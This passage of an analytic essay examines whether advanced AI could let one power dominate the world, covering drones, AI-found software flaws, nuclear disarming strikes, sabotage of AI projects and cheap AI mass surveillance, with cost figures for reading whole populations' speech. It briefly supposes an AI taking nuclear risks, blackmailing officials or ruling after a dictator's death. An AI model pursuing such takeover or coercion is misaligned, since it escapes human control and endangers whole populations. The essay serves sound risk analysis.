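However, drones also favor large forces. Both sides keep finding ways to jam them, catch them in nets or shoot them down, so an army needs a constant supply of new ones. Weisiger expects the rate of resupply to limit even a military run by artificial general intelligence (AI that can do whatever people can do). For now this limit restrains everyone, but it would restrain a leader far less if its robots could build factories and drones much faster than anyone else's. Drones might then help that leader conquer.

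Small groups gain less from drones than one would expect from the low price of each. A militia or terrorist cell can buy a few and kill people with them, but inflicting a thousand casualties a day and keeping up with new countermeasures both require a national industry. Cheap drones can therefore make a province harder to govern without enabling it to win independence.

Better AI would improve how an army uses its drones, but it couldn't guarantee victory. Weisiger points out that armies avoid being predictable so that no single plan always beats them. In rock-paper-scissors, an extreme case, even a perfect intelligence wins only a third of the time against an opponent who chooses at random. Skill matters far more in war, but even Germany's victory over France in 1940, perhaps the best modern example of one great power outwitting another, was a gamble. The French and British could have cut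 off the attacking army if they had understood the plan sooner.

### AI that finds software flaws

Security researchers might use AI to find a critical flaw in a programming language that most websites depend on. If they report it privately, the language's maintainers can start fixing it before any attacker knows about it. If word leaks early, attackers may use their own AI to find the flaw too, and websites may have to limit access until the fix is ready.

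Defenders in such a case have the advantage only because they found the flaw first. If attackers find it first, they can break in undetected, perhaps for months, before defenders learn the flaw exists.

After a flaw is found, servers stay vulnerable until their operators install the fix, and attackers can study the published fix to locate the flaw. Suppose half the remaining vulnerable servers are fixed every two days. If attackers need ten days to build a working attack, about 3 percent of the servers are still vulnerable when they finish. If AI cuts that time to one day, about 71 percent are still vulnerable. AI may therefore help attackers a great deal in the days after each discovery, even if defenders' software ends up with far fewer flaws.

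An AI company can help defenders by giving them its model first. In 2026, Anthropic did this through Project Glasswing, which gave partners such as Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase early access to Claude Mythos so that they could repair their systems. The model could find and exploit flaws on its own. Open-weight models lag some months behind closed ones in hacking, so defenders have about that long to fix the flaws the newest model can find before anyone can download a similar one. Hospitals and small towns with old equipment may need much longer.

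Early access also gives power to whoever grants it, since a company that decides who may search for flaws first also decides who stays exposed. A government with the same exclusive access could break into its rivals' systems, so AI hacking might favor a singleton. In the table above, an attacker who finds 50 flaws before the defender finds any knows 50 zero-days, twice as many as when both search equally hard.

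Knowing many flaws would not by itself let an attacker disable a great power. Weisiger considers hacking the area where advanced AI is most likely to far outperform people, but notes that cyberattacks have never crippled a whole society, even in Ukraine, where Russia had strong reasons to try. Militaries can also keep critical systems off any network, a precaution called an air gap. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli program that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, used four zero-days and crossed an air gap on portable drives. Attackers can therefore cross an air gap, but they can't count on crossing thousands at once.

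For the next few years, AI that finds software flaws will probably help small groups launch attacks and give the leading developers a temporary advantage. Later it could favor defenders, if they fix flaws faster than new code introduces them. AI now writes a large share of new code, so this balance depends partly on whether its code has fewer flaws than code written by people.

### Biological weapons

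A disease that spreads from person to person could let a few people kill as many as a large weapons program might, so in Hirshleifer's terms size would hardly matter. The main worry about AI is that it could give more people the expert help they now lack. That lack mattered when Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with plenty of money and some trained scientists, tried and failed to use biological weapons in the early 1990s.

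Such weapons are poorly suited to conquest. An epidemic could spread to the attacker's own people, and it cannot occupy territory or collect taxes. But it can make any government less able to guarantee security. A world ruler would have to prevent small groups from using such weapons, which would require controlling laboratories on every continent. Some writers see the same danger as a reason for states to create a world authority by agreement.

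Partial defenses work better against epidemics than against hackers. If each infected person infects three others, one case leads to about 59,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection. If clean indoor air, masks and early detection cut transmission by half, the tenth round has about 58. Cutting it by two-thirds stops the growth. By contrast, a defender who has fixed half the flaws in a computer system may still lose everything to one that remains.

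The main difficulty in using vaccines to defend against biological weapons is speed. In the Covid-19 pandemic, the first vaccines to pass large trials were approved about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was extremely fast by earlier standards. AI may shorten vaccine design more than testing and manufacturing. For now, biological weapons favor attackers and small groups, and they threaten every state, including a would-be singleton.

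### Steering AI toward defense

Since the same advances can help either side, some people want developers to work on the defensive uses first. The best-known advocate is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed speeding up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as better vaccines, clean indoor air, secure software and tools for checking information. He called the approach d/acc, for defensive (or decentralized) acceleration.

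Part of Buterin's argument is that people need a powerful protector when attack is easy, and the strongest protector can absorb the others. Easy defense lets small communities stay independent, as the Swiss did in their mountains. If this is right, defensive technology makes a singleton less likely because it makes conquest harder for a leader and gives weaker states less reason to ask for the leader's protection.

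One objection is that few technologies are purely defensive. An AI model that finds software flaws for a program's maintainers can also find them for thieves, and an interceptor drone can carry a bomb to a parked aircraft. A strong defense also makes it safer for its owner to attack. Developers can still choose to build some technologies that favor defenders, such as air filters and vaccines, which are hard to turn into weapons. Even when a tool works equally well for attackers, a company can give defenders access to it several months earlier.

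A partial shift toward defense could also leave states worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage, since they can then deter attack with few arms. When offense has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and less destructive. They do worst in between, where deterrence takes many arms and any wars are large. But these results concern the states' welfare, not their chance of staying independent. Short, less destructive wars of conquest would help one power absorb the rest, so someone who mainly fears a singleton might accept spending more on arms.

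The price of defenses also matters. If only the richest states can buy good AI defenses, small countries may have to depend on a large one for protection. Free security software or a cheap interceptor would do more to keep the world multipolar than an equally effective system that cost billions.

The hardest case for d/acc is an AI so far ahead that no prepared defense would hold. To address this, Buterin's follow-up, *d/acc: one year later* (2025), suggested building an emergency brake into the world's large AI computers. The computers would run only while several international bodies gave weekly approval, and those bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Each approval would cover all the machines at once, so nobody could use the brake against a single rival. But the brake would give a great advantage to anyone who had evaded it. After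 a 99 percent cut, a project that had secretly kept 3 percent of the world's chips running would have about three times as much computing power as everyone else combined.

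## Whether a leader could disarm nuclear-armed rivals

A leader with far better AI or a far larger economy would still have to make its rivals obey, including those with nuclear weapons. The closest historical case is the period when only the United States had the atomic bomb. According to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, this period lasted from the first American test on July 16, 1945, to the first Soviet test on August 29, 1949.

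### The American monopoly

The United States had very few bombs for most of those four years. The figures below come from the Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993*.

| Year | American nuclear weapons | Total yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |

Delivering the bombs was also hard. Until mid-1948 only 30 to 35 bombers could carry an atomic bomb, and they needed bases abroad to reach Soviet targets. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a book chapter on the early Cold War, reports that a crew of 39 took nearly two days to assemble one bomb, and that in mid-1948 all the crews together could ready only two a day. At that rate, readying the 50 bombs of 1948 would have taken 25 days. General Curtis LeMay took over the bomber force late that year and ordered a simulated attack,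 in which no crew hit its target. In 303 practice runs, about half the bombs would have landed more than 10,100 feet from their targets, too far for a Hiroshima-sized bomb to be effective.

Meanwhile, the Soviet army could have taken Western Europe. It had about 175 divisions and could expand to 320 within a month, while the Western powers could muster about ten. American planners thought the Soviets could overrun the continent in two to six months. Some of these estimates were exaggerated, but the planners still did not expect to stop an invasion. They planned to retreat, bomb Soviet industry for as long as necessary, and raise an army to retake the continent, much as in the Second World War. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes the Harmon Report of 1949, which estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of the country's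 industry. The report also warned that the attacks might unify the Soviet people and strengthen their will to fight.

Some officers still wanted to strike first. Admiral Ralph Ofstie argued for a heavily nuclear preventive war in a classified memo. In December 1947 a board that had evaluated the bomb tests at Bikini asked for a new definition of aggression, so that American forces could attack an enemy preparing to attack them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the report to President Truman and bracketed the passages about this for his attention. Truman never adopted the idea, and later wrote that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile thinks such memoirs make the policy of the time look more peaceful than it was, since the war plans aimed to win with atomic bombs. But Americans strongly believed that their country should never strike first. In 1950, when the Soviets also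 had the bomb, General Orvil Anderson lost his command for publicly recommending preventive war.

Others hoped threats would be enough. According to Perkins (1994), the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly to threaten the Soviets with war unless they accepted a world government or international control of atomic energy. The United States proposed international control in the Baruch Plan of 1946, but without an ultimatum.

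The American monopoly on the bomb seems to have made Stalin cautious. Soviet leaders gave up their claim to occupy part of Japan, withdrew from Iran and dropped their demands on Turkey. They also blockaded West Berlin in 1948, during the monopoly, and accepted defeat when the Americans found a way around the blockade. There is little direct evidence of how much the bomb affected their decisions about Berlin. In any case, the Soviets kept control of Eastern Europe and continued building their own bomb.

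A nuclear monopoly of seven years instead of four could have given American leaders far more leverage, because they had almost nothing to threaten anyone with for the first three. By 1952, the year it first tested a hydrogen bomb, the United States had 841 nuclear weapons, though the stockpile might have grown more slowly without the Soviet test of 1949, which was one reason for the buildup. An AI developer with a lead of a few months would face the same shortage of weapons if it had to build them in large numbers before it could use its advantage.

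### What a rival's nuclear weapons prevent

Unlike the Soviet Union in 1948, Russia and China can strike American cities, and their nuclear forces are designed to do so even after absorbing a nuclear attack. This is called a second-strike capability.

In Perry World House's essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon explains why the ability to disarm a nuclear-armed rival matters so much. Before nuclear weapons, a country had to defeat its enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, so the country with more soldiers and factories usually had the advantage. A nuclear state can destroy its enemy's cities even while losing on the battlefield. Fearon compares older wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and nuclear crises to auctions in which each side bids by accepting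 more risk. In such a crisis, the side that cares more about the outcome may prevail over a stronger opponent.

North Korea is the clearest example of a nuclear-armed state that far richer rivals have been unable to disarm. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment says on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output. That is ten times the gap that Sytsma's model of economic dominance treats as decisive. However, nuclear weapons may not be the only reason for this failure, because North Korea was hard to attack even before it had them, as its artillery and missiles threatened Seoul.

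Nuclear weapons mostly protect a state's survival and its most important interests. A leader in AI might control most countries that lack them and leave a few nuclear powers alone inside their borders. The leader would then dominate much of the world, but it would not be a singleton by Bostrom's 2005 definition, because those powers could still destroy its cities. To remove that threat by force, it would have to destroy their weapons before launch, stop the missiles in flight, or block the order to fire.

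### Why near-perfect success is required

Suppose a rival can launch 200 warheads and the leader has a 99 percent chance of stopping each one. On average, two will still arrive. If the failures are independent, the chance that none arrives is 0.99 to the 200th power, or about 13 percent.

| Reliability against each warhead | Expected to arrive out of 200 | Chance that none arrives |
|---|---|---|
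| 90% | 20 | Less than one in a billion |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 98% |

A leader can combine methods. If a first strike destroys 99 percent of a rival's warheads and missile defenses stop 99 percent of the rest, only one in 10,000 gets through, as in the bottom row. The rival can respond by building more warheads. With 2,000 instead of 200, the chance that none arrives falls from 98 to 82 percent at the same reliability. Frightened states have built very quickly. The American stockpile reached 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013).

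The failures might not be independent, however. A system might stop everything 99 times out of 100 and nothing the other time. The expected number of arrivals would still be two, but the leader would have a 99 percent chance of escaping unharmed and a 1 percent chance of being hit by all 200. A hidden software flaw could cause such a failure. No government could measure the risk beforehand, because it could never test the whole system against a real attack.

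The reliability the leader needs also depends on how much damage it would accept. At 99 percent reliability, there is a 98 percent chance that no more than five of the 200 warheads arrive. Winter-Levy describes a long dispute about such cases. Most academic theorists think the prospect of losing a handful of cities is enough to deter anybody, so the ability to destroy 90 percent of an arsenal hardly matters. American policy has long been based on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and that the ability to limit damage makes threats more believable. A reckless dictator might take the risk, and so might an AI that has no cities to lose.

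### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies mostly listen for them. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other. AI could help by combining faint signals from many kinds of sensors. But Winter-Levy points out that watching even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of underwater drones, and that some would have to operate where the rival could destroy them. He cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

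However, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines for parts of the 1960s to 1980s, because they were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. So the safety of one country's submarines is weak evidence about the safety of another's. Even in those years, the Navy never came close to being able to destroy all the Soviet submarines at once, and a single missed submarine could have carried as many as 200 warheads.

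Missiles on trucks are probably more vulnerable. Satellites and other sensors collect more data than human analysts can examine, and AI is well suited to searching it for launchers. But the defenses are cheap. A country can cover roads with netting, move launchers under cloud or at night, and build decoys. If 100 launchers each have nine convincing decoys, an attacker has to destroy 1,000 targets instead of 100.

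The attacker also has to succeed everywhere at about the same time. If it has a 95 percent chance of destroying each of six submarines and a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, its chance of destroying them all is only about 27 percent, even before counting bombers and missiles in silos.

AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* is less reassuring, arguing that AI-assisted research could change the balance by the mid-2030s. At the other extreme, Edward Geist of RAND, whose work Fearon cites, argues that combining the sensor data well enough for a disarming strike may be too hard for any computer. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far. The case for deterrence doesn't need such a strong claim, because the defender needs only one countermeasure that works.

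### Missile defense

A long-range missile from Russia or China can reach the United States in about 30 minutes. A defense has to detect the launch, tell real warheads from decoys and hit objects moving at some 20 times the speed of sound. Winter-Levy says the United States might spend about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

More interceptors would help. If each one hits 80 percent of the time, as in the earlier example, six fired at the same warhead would all miss only about once in 16,000 times. Firing six at each of 200 warheads takes 1,200 interceptors and gives about a 99 percent chance of stopping them all. But if every warhead travels with ten decoys that the defense can't tell apart from it, the defender needs 13,200 interceptors. The six shots may also all miss for the same reason, such as an error in the tracking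 software, in which case firing more would not help.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggests that robot factories could overcome the problem of cost by making thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*). This is plausible if AI causes an industrial explosion, and old comparisons between the price of an interceptor and the price of a decoy would then be of little use.

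But rivals would probably see such a buildup, and they would not have to rely on ordinary missiles. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defenses. Lawfare notes that nuclear weapons are primitive technology by today's standards, and that the first ones contained no computers. A country far behind in AI can therefore still build more of them.

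### Disabling command systems

Of the three approaches, experts find an attack on the systems that carry launch orders the hardest to judge. AI is already good at finding software flaws, and outsiders know little about how well governments protect these networks. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to weaken command systems.

Governments have prepared for the loss of their leaders and communications. The American nuclear command system has more than 150 parts, and some countries have command bunkers about 700 meters underground. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if its leadership was gone. Breaking into a network may therefore delay retaliation without preventing it, and the attacker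 would still have to find and destroy the weapons. If the victim noticed the intrusion early, they might take it for the start of a nuclear attack.

Fearon notes that governments can separate nuclear systems more strictly from other networks. He offers no defense against an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge, but doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the world's five biggest problems if such an AI existed.

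Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. To act on this, the president would have to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons based on the output of a system that nobody could fully check. The president would also face more than one rival. A report by the think tank CNAS (2025) describes a nuclear order with three major powers instead of the previous two. A leader with a 90 percent chance of disarming each of two rivals would have an 81 percent chance of disarming both, if the two attempts were independent. An attack on one would also put the other on alert.

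### How quickly an advantage could become usable

People who expect AI to let a leader disarm nuclear-armed rivals usually imagine a very fast change. As Amadori and colleagues summarize this view, an intelligence explosion puts the leader too far ahead to catch, and new weapons then make every existing defense obsolete. Aschenbrenner expects the advantage to be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents." Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggest in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that if only one country had superintelligence, it might overpower the others as easily as Spain's conquistadors overpowered the Aztecs. Unlike nuclear-armed states, however, the Aztecs had no way to destroy their attacker's cities.

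Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a decisive military advantage requires a leap in capability that is extremely rapid and defeats nuclear deterrence. If progress is gradual, other states can keep up through their own projects. On this point they cite *Engines of Power* (2023), in which Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe argue that technologies as general as electricity change warfare slowly, because their effects come through the wider economy.

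Weisiger also expects friction, since early military AI would probably have blind spots that an enemy could exploit. Even a leader that won on the battlefield might fail to get what it wanted, as the United States did in Afghanistan and Iraq despite its ample military power. Fearon adds that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories to build it, and that an army has to make thousands of small decisions before it can use the swarm well.

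These arguments rely on experience with people and organizations that change slowly. A leader whose robots built the factories and did the fighting would avoid some of the delay, but it would have to avoid a great deal of it. If a national missile defense normally takes ten years to build, it would still take a year if AI made construction ten times as fast. That is longer than any AI developer's lead on most current measurements. A six-month lead would be enough only if construction became more than twenty times as fast, or if the lead grew in the meantime.

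Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI improves faster than other states adapt. Interceptors and ocean sensors are visible, so rivals would have time to respond, but better software for analyzing the intelligence a state already collects could remain secret. If AI ever makes a disarming strike temporarily possible, the threatened country may therefore not know it. Winter-Levy and Lalwani both say a very fast takeoff could change their conclusions.

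### Striking before the leader gets there

A rival that expected to lose its deterrent would have a reason to attack while it still could, even if it was wrong to believe that the leader was about to gain a decisive advantage.

In a simple model, the rival thinks there is a probability *p* that the leader will soon dominate it. An attack on the leader's data centers has a probability *s* of preventing this and a probability *q* of starting a nuclear war. If the rival considers domination and nuclear war equally bad, and ignores other costs, it should attack when *p* is greater than *q/s*. With a 50 percent chance of success and a 20 percent chance of nuclear war, it should attack if it believes domination is more than 40 percent likely. If the chance of nuclear war rises to 50 percent, it should never attack. The leader's nuclear weapons therefore help protect its AI project by raising the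 risk that an attack would start a nuclear war.

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who wants to race for a decisive advantage has to take the danger of an attack by a rival seriously, since the belief that justifies racing would also justify the attack. They allow that a rival might not attack if it didn't understand what was at stake, didn't know about the project, or thought it could still win. They consider secrecy unlikely for a project that would need so many chips.

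Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are more doubtful that a state would go to war over this. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over computer research that looks harmless. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a state might do so again if it saw clear signs that a rival's AI was in an intelligence explosion. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Perry World House collection, points out that China might not want to attack, because it could let the Americans go first and copy what they built.

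Sabotage would be less drastic than war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to disrupt any rival's attempt to dominate through AI, starting with espionage and cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centers. They hope the threat will deter everyone from trying, and call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It is uncertain whether cyberattacks alone could stop a large project, but they might only need to delay it. If sabotage delayed the leader by six months, a rival six months behind would catch up, provided its own project escaped retaliation.

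A war could end the leader's advantage in the same way. Most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, which is already the most likely place for the United States and China to fight. If fighting destroyed the chip plants there, the leader would lose the supply it needed to stay ahead. A false belief that one country was about to dominate the world could therefore start a war that prevented any country from doing so.

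The leader could promise not to use its advantage, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the promise would have to be credible to remove the incentive to attack. It is hard to make such a promise credible when the leader's own politicians and executives say they are racing to achieve superiority. A weaker state might also protect its ability to retaliate by dispersing its weapons, letting lower-ranking officers launch them, or automating part of the launch decision, as the Soviets did with Perimeter. Each of these steps would make a disarming strike less likely to work, but would also increase the risk of an accidental nuclear war.

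## Cheap, pervasive surveillance

A leader that had overcome every rival would still have to govern several billion people, many of whom would want to be rid of it. Surveillance matters mostly at this stage, when the leader has to maintain internal control and stop anyone from escaping it.

### Collecting, interpreting and acting

To watch a population, a government has to collect information about people, interpret it, and act on what it learns. Cameras, phones and payment records made collection cheap years ago. AI is now making interpretation cheap too. Action will continue to depend mostly on police officers until machines can make arrests.

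The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, shows how much labor interpreting surveillance used to take. According to BStU, the agency that kept its files, the Stasi had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 informants by 1988. In a country of 16.7 million, that was one employee for every 183 people, and one employee or informant for every 60. At the height of Stalin's terror in the 1930s, the Soviet secret police had about one officer for every 5,830 people.

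Even the Stasi could closely watch only a small part of the population. Watching one person around the clock takes 4.2 officers, if each works 40 hours a week. If all the Stasi's full-time employees had done nothing else, they could have watched about 22,000 people, or one East German in 770. Otherwise it relied on opened mail, hidden microphones and neighbors who decided for themselves which remarks to report.

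### The price of watching everyone

In 2019 Bostrom imagined a system that would watch everybody all the time to stop individuals from using a future weapon that anyone could make. Each person would wear an ironically named "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. AI would examine the video and sound as they arrived and pass anything suspicious to a human officer, who could speak to the wearer through the tag or send a police unit or a drone. Bostrom acknowledged that such a system could help despots protect themselves from rebellion.

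Bostrom calculated that if the system cost $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of world output. The real cost could be higher or lower. The Stasi had about one officer for every 183 people, and $140 for each of those people comes to about $25,600, which might pay one officer a modest salary. At that price, a government could tag everyone for roughly what a force as large as the Stasi would cost. Bostrom also thought that the savings from lower crime might exceed the cost, so even a government with no interest in repression might be tempted to adopt the system.

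Reading what people say would cost far less than $140. People speak perhaps 16,000 words a day, or about 21,000 tokens in English, so 30,000 tokens a day would also cover what they write. For 8 billion people, that comes to about 88 quadrillion tokens a year.

| Price per million tokens | Cost per person per year | Cost for 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | $0.55 | $4.4 billion |
| $0.10 | $1.10 | $8.8 billion |
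| $1 | $11 | $88 billion |
| $20 | $219 | $1.75 trillion |

In August 2025, OpenAI already charged only $0.05 per million input tokens for its smallest GPT-5 model. The $20 in the bottom row is the price of output from Claude Opus 5.5, which overstates the cost of reading because companies charge less for input. If a government had a cheap model read everything and pass one conversation in a thousand to an expensive model, it would spend about $6 billion a year. At $0.10 per million tokens, reading everything said in a country the size of East Germany would cost $18 million a year, or about $200 for each person the Stasi employed.

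Transcribing speech may cost more than reading the transcripts. At an ordinary pace, speaking 16,000 words a day takes a little under two hours. If transcription costs 5 cents an hour, that comes to about $33 per person per year, 30 times as much as reading the transcripts at $0.10 per million tokens. Recording speech also requires supplying and maintaining microphones. Messages and emails are already text, so a government that only wants to read those can avoid both expenses.

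### False alarms

A system that reads everything will flag many innocent people if the people it is looking for are rare. Suppose one person in a million is plotting an attack, and the system detects 99 percent of plotters but also flags 0.1 percent of everyone else. In a population of a million, it would flag about a thousand innocent people and, almost always, the one plotter, so a flagged person would have only about a 0.1 percent chance of being guilty. In a population of 8 billion, it would flag about 8 million innocent people and miss about 80 of the 8,000 plotters.

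A second test that wrongly flags 1 percent of the innocent people it examines could cut the thousand false alarms to ten. But this works only if the two tests make different mistakes, and two copies of one model may make the same ones.

The period over which an error rate is measured matters as much as the rate itself. If the system wrongly flags 0.1 percent of people every day, the average person will be flagged about once every 2.7 years. At two hours per investigation, the world's daily false alarms would keep about 3.2 million officers busy full time. A worldwide force with as many employees per head as the Stasi would have 44 million. False alarms would therefore be a terrible burden on innocent people, but they wouldn't make the system unworkable for a ruler who didn't care about that burden.

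The more frightened people are, the more mistakes they would accept. Bostrom suggested that after several cities had been destroyed, people might support jailing a hundred innocents for every real plotter. The system in the example flags a thousand innocents for every plotter, so even those people might demand a more accurate system.

Rebellions are easier to detect than lone attackers because they involve more people. If each member of a conspiracy has a 10 percent chance of giving it away, a group of 20 has a 12 percent chance of staying hidden, and a group of 100 has about one chance in 38,000. These figures assume the members' risks are independent, and would be much too low if all the members used the same safe method of communication. Still, preventing a revolution takes a far less sensitive surveillance system than stopping every terrorist.

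Opponents could also create false alarms on purpose. If one person in a hundred started talking like a plotter, the system would flag about 11,000 people per million instead of 1,000. The first few thousand volunteers would be in danger, and would need some way to organize before the police reached them.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence that AI surveillance reduces unrest comes from *AI-tocracy*, a study of facial recognition in China by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023). They collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from a news database. They matched these by place and date with about three million government purchasing contracts, of which 28,023 were between facial-recognition companies and police or other security agencies.

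Local governments bought more of this AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area that usually includes a city and its surroundings) was one standard deviation higher, purchases in the next quarter were about 0.2 standard deviations higher. This makes the AI's effect hard to measure, because the places that buy the most also have the most unrest.

Beraja and colleagues addressed this problem by using the weather, which affects how likely unrest is but which police can't control. They used a statistical procedure to select the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measurements, their combinations, and whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. They then checked whether weather that usually brings unrest brought less of it to prefectures whose police had already bought more AI.

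A stock of police AI one standard deviation larger reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter. Where the police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the reduction was at least half, but cameras alone had no such effect. If bad weather would normally have led to four additional incidents, it would lead to about three with more AI, and to two or fewer with more AI and more cameras. The result for cameras fits the idea that interpretation was the bottleneck, since extra video is of little use if nobody can look through it. Police departments that bought AI also hired fewer officers the following year, and a larger share of the new hires worked at desks.

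The size of the effect is uncertain. In the simplest estimate, the margin of error runs from almost no reduction in unrest to a reduction of about half. The AI purchases were also not random, so a prefecture that bought a lot of police AI may have cracked down in other ways at the same time. This explanation is less likely because AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools had no clear effect on unrest, and accounting for police hiring hardly changed the result.

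Reducing local protests is also far from preventing a revolution or a palace coup. Beraja and colleagues caution that China's political stability does not rest mainly on AI. Their data end in 2020, so they cover facial recognition but not systems that understand conversations.

The evidence on language models so far concerns what officials and their suppliers want to build. In February 2025 OpenAI reported banning accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug and promote a social media monitoring tool meant to send Chinese authorities reports on protests in Western countries. In October it described a user who asked for help planning a system to compare the travel bookings of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, with police records. OpenAI could not see whether any police force went on to use the tools.

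Language models may also make a population harder to control. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Truex mentions optimists who think chatbots could undermine dictatorships because chatbots are difficult to censor. A government can order domestic companies to train their models to avoid forbidden subjects, as China does, but it is harder to censor an open-weight model that someone has downloaded and runs at home.

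### Whether surveillance keeps a regime in power

In his chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan says that better surveillance would make it easier to root out dissent but would probably not make totalitarianism last longer. He is often cited for the view that technology could make totalitarian rule permanent, but he doesn't think surveillance would be the reason, because the Soviet and Chinese regimes were already very secure against their own people. They were at their most stable under Stalin and Mao, when millions were starving. After Stalin, the Soviet government kept the country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year.

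On Caplan's account, these regimes changed because new leaders were no longer willing to do what was needed to sustain them. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave laborers, Deng Xiaoping turned China toward markets, and Gorbachev began reforms that he lost control of. Officials, especially the most senior, could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could isolate itself to keep its future leaders loyal, but then it would fall behind its rivals. Caplan worries about technologies that solve the problem of succession, such as drugs that keep a dictator alive, or brain scans and genetic tests that screen out doubters before they rise through the ranks. 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* adds that a dictator might leave an AI in charge to pursue the same goals after his death.

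East Germany supports Caplan's view of surveillance. In June 1989 the Stasi knew of 160 opposition groups with about 2,500 members (German History in Documents and Images, *Stasi Report on the Size and Structure of the East German Opposition*, 1989). It had 36 full-time employees for each of those members. Protesters occupied its Erfurt office that December and stormed its Berlin headquarters in January 1990. The Stasi had collected and interpreted plenty of information, but Hungary had opened its border, Gorbachev would not send troops, and the East German leaders were unwilling to carry out a massacre.

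Caplan may still underestimate what surveillance could do inside a ruling party. Gorbachev recalled telling his wife, the night before he became leader in March 1985, that they could not go on living like this. They were talking in the garden for fear of microphones indoors. A tag around his neck would have recorded the remark, and a model that analyzed every senior official's conversations might have detected his doubts years earlier. Such monitoring could not have detected doubts that an official never voiced. It would also have given whoever read the recordings leverage over the entire leadership, and a ruler might reasonably fear that person more than any reformer.

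In *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?* (2021), Robin Hanson reaches a similar conclusion about surveillance from a different starting point, that rebellion is a problem of coordination. In his account, a government falls when people who together hold enough of the local military power agree to act against it. To prevent this, the government has to keep them from discovering that they agree, by controlling schools and news, planting spies, and spying on the officials who run these programs.

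Hanson doubted that AI would change much. He argued that rebels could evade any AI below human level by talking indirectly, and that lazy or disloyal enforcers might help them. He also didn't think it would matter much if a government could kill people at the press of a button, since governments already find it easy to kill opponents who are not organized.

His point about indirect talk is weaker now than when he made it, because language models in 2026 are much better at understanding hints, jokes and code words than those of 2021. Two old friends can still allude to something only they know, but a rebellion has to recruit strangers, and a good model can probably understand a hint that strangers can understand. His point about enforcers is unaffected as long as the enforcers are human.

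Hanson's more important argument is that such control is expensive, so a totalitarian society tends to lose to outside competitors that don't pay for it. If control slows growth by 1 percentage point a year, after 50 years the economy will be about 40 percent smaller than it would have been. A world government would have no competitors and could bear these costs indefinitely, which is why Hanson, like Caplan, worries about that case most.

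Cheap AI could weaken this check. Control required paying informers and censors, but much of the damage came from keeping people away from foreign books, travel and trade. If a government can monitor everyone's conversations, it may be able to let people travel and do business abroad and punish only those who return with ideas it opposes. It could then keep control without closing its borders, and so keep learning from its rivals.

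The findings from China also suggest that repression can bring some economic benefits. Beraja and colleagues found that companies produced about 49 percent more software in the two years after winning their first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest. The increase included products for ordinary businesses, and the companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting. The study did not measure what repression costs the rest of the economy, so it doesn't show a net benefit. But it is evidence against the idea that a police state must fall behind in the technology it uses for control.

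### From secure regimes to a singleton

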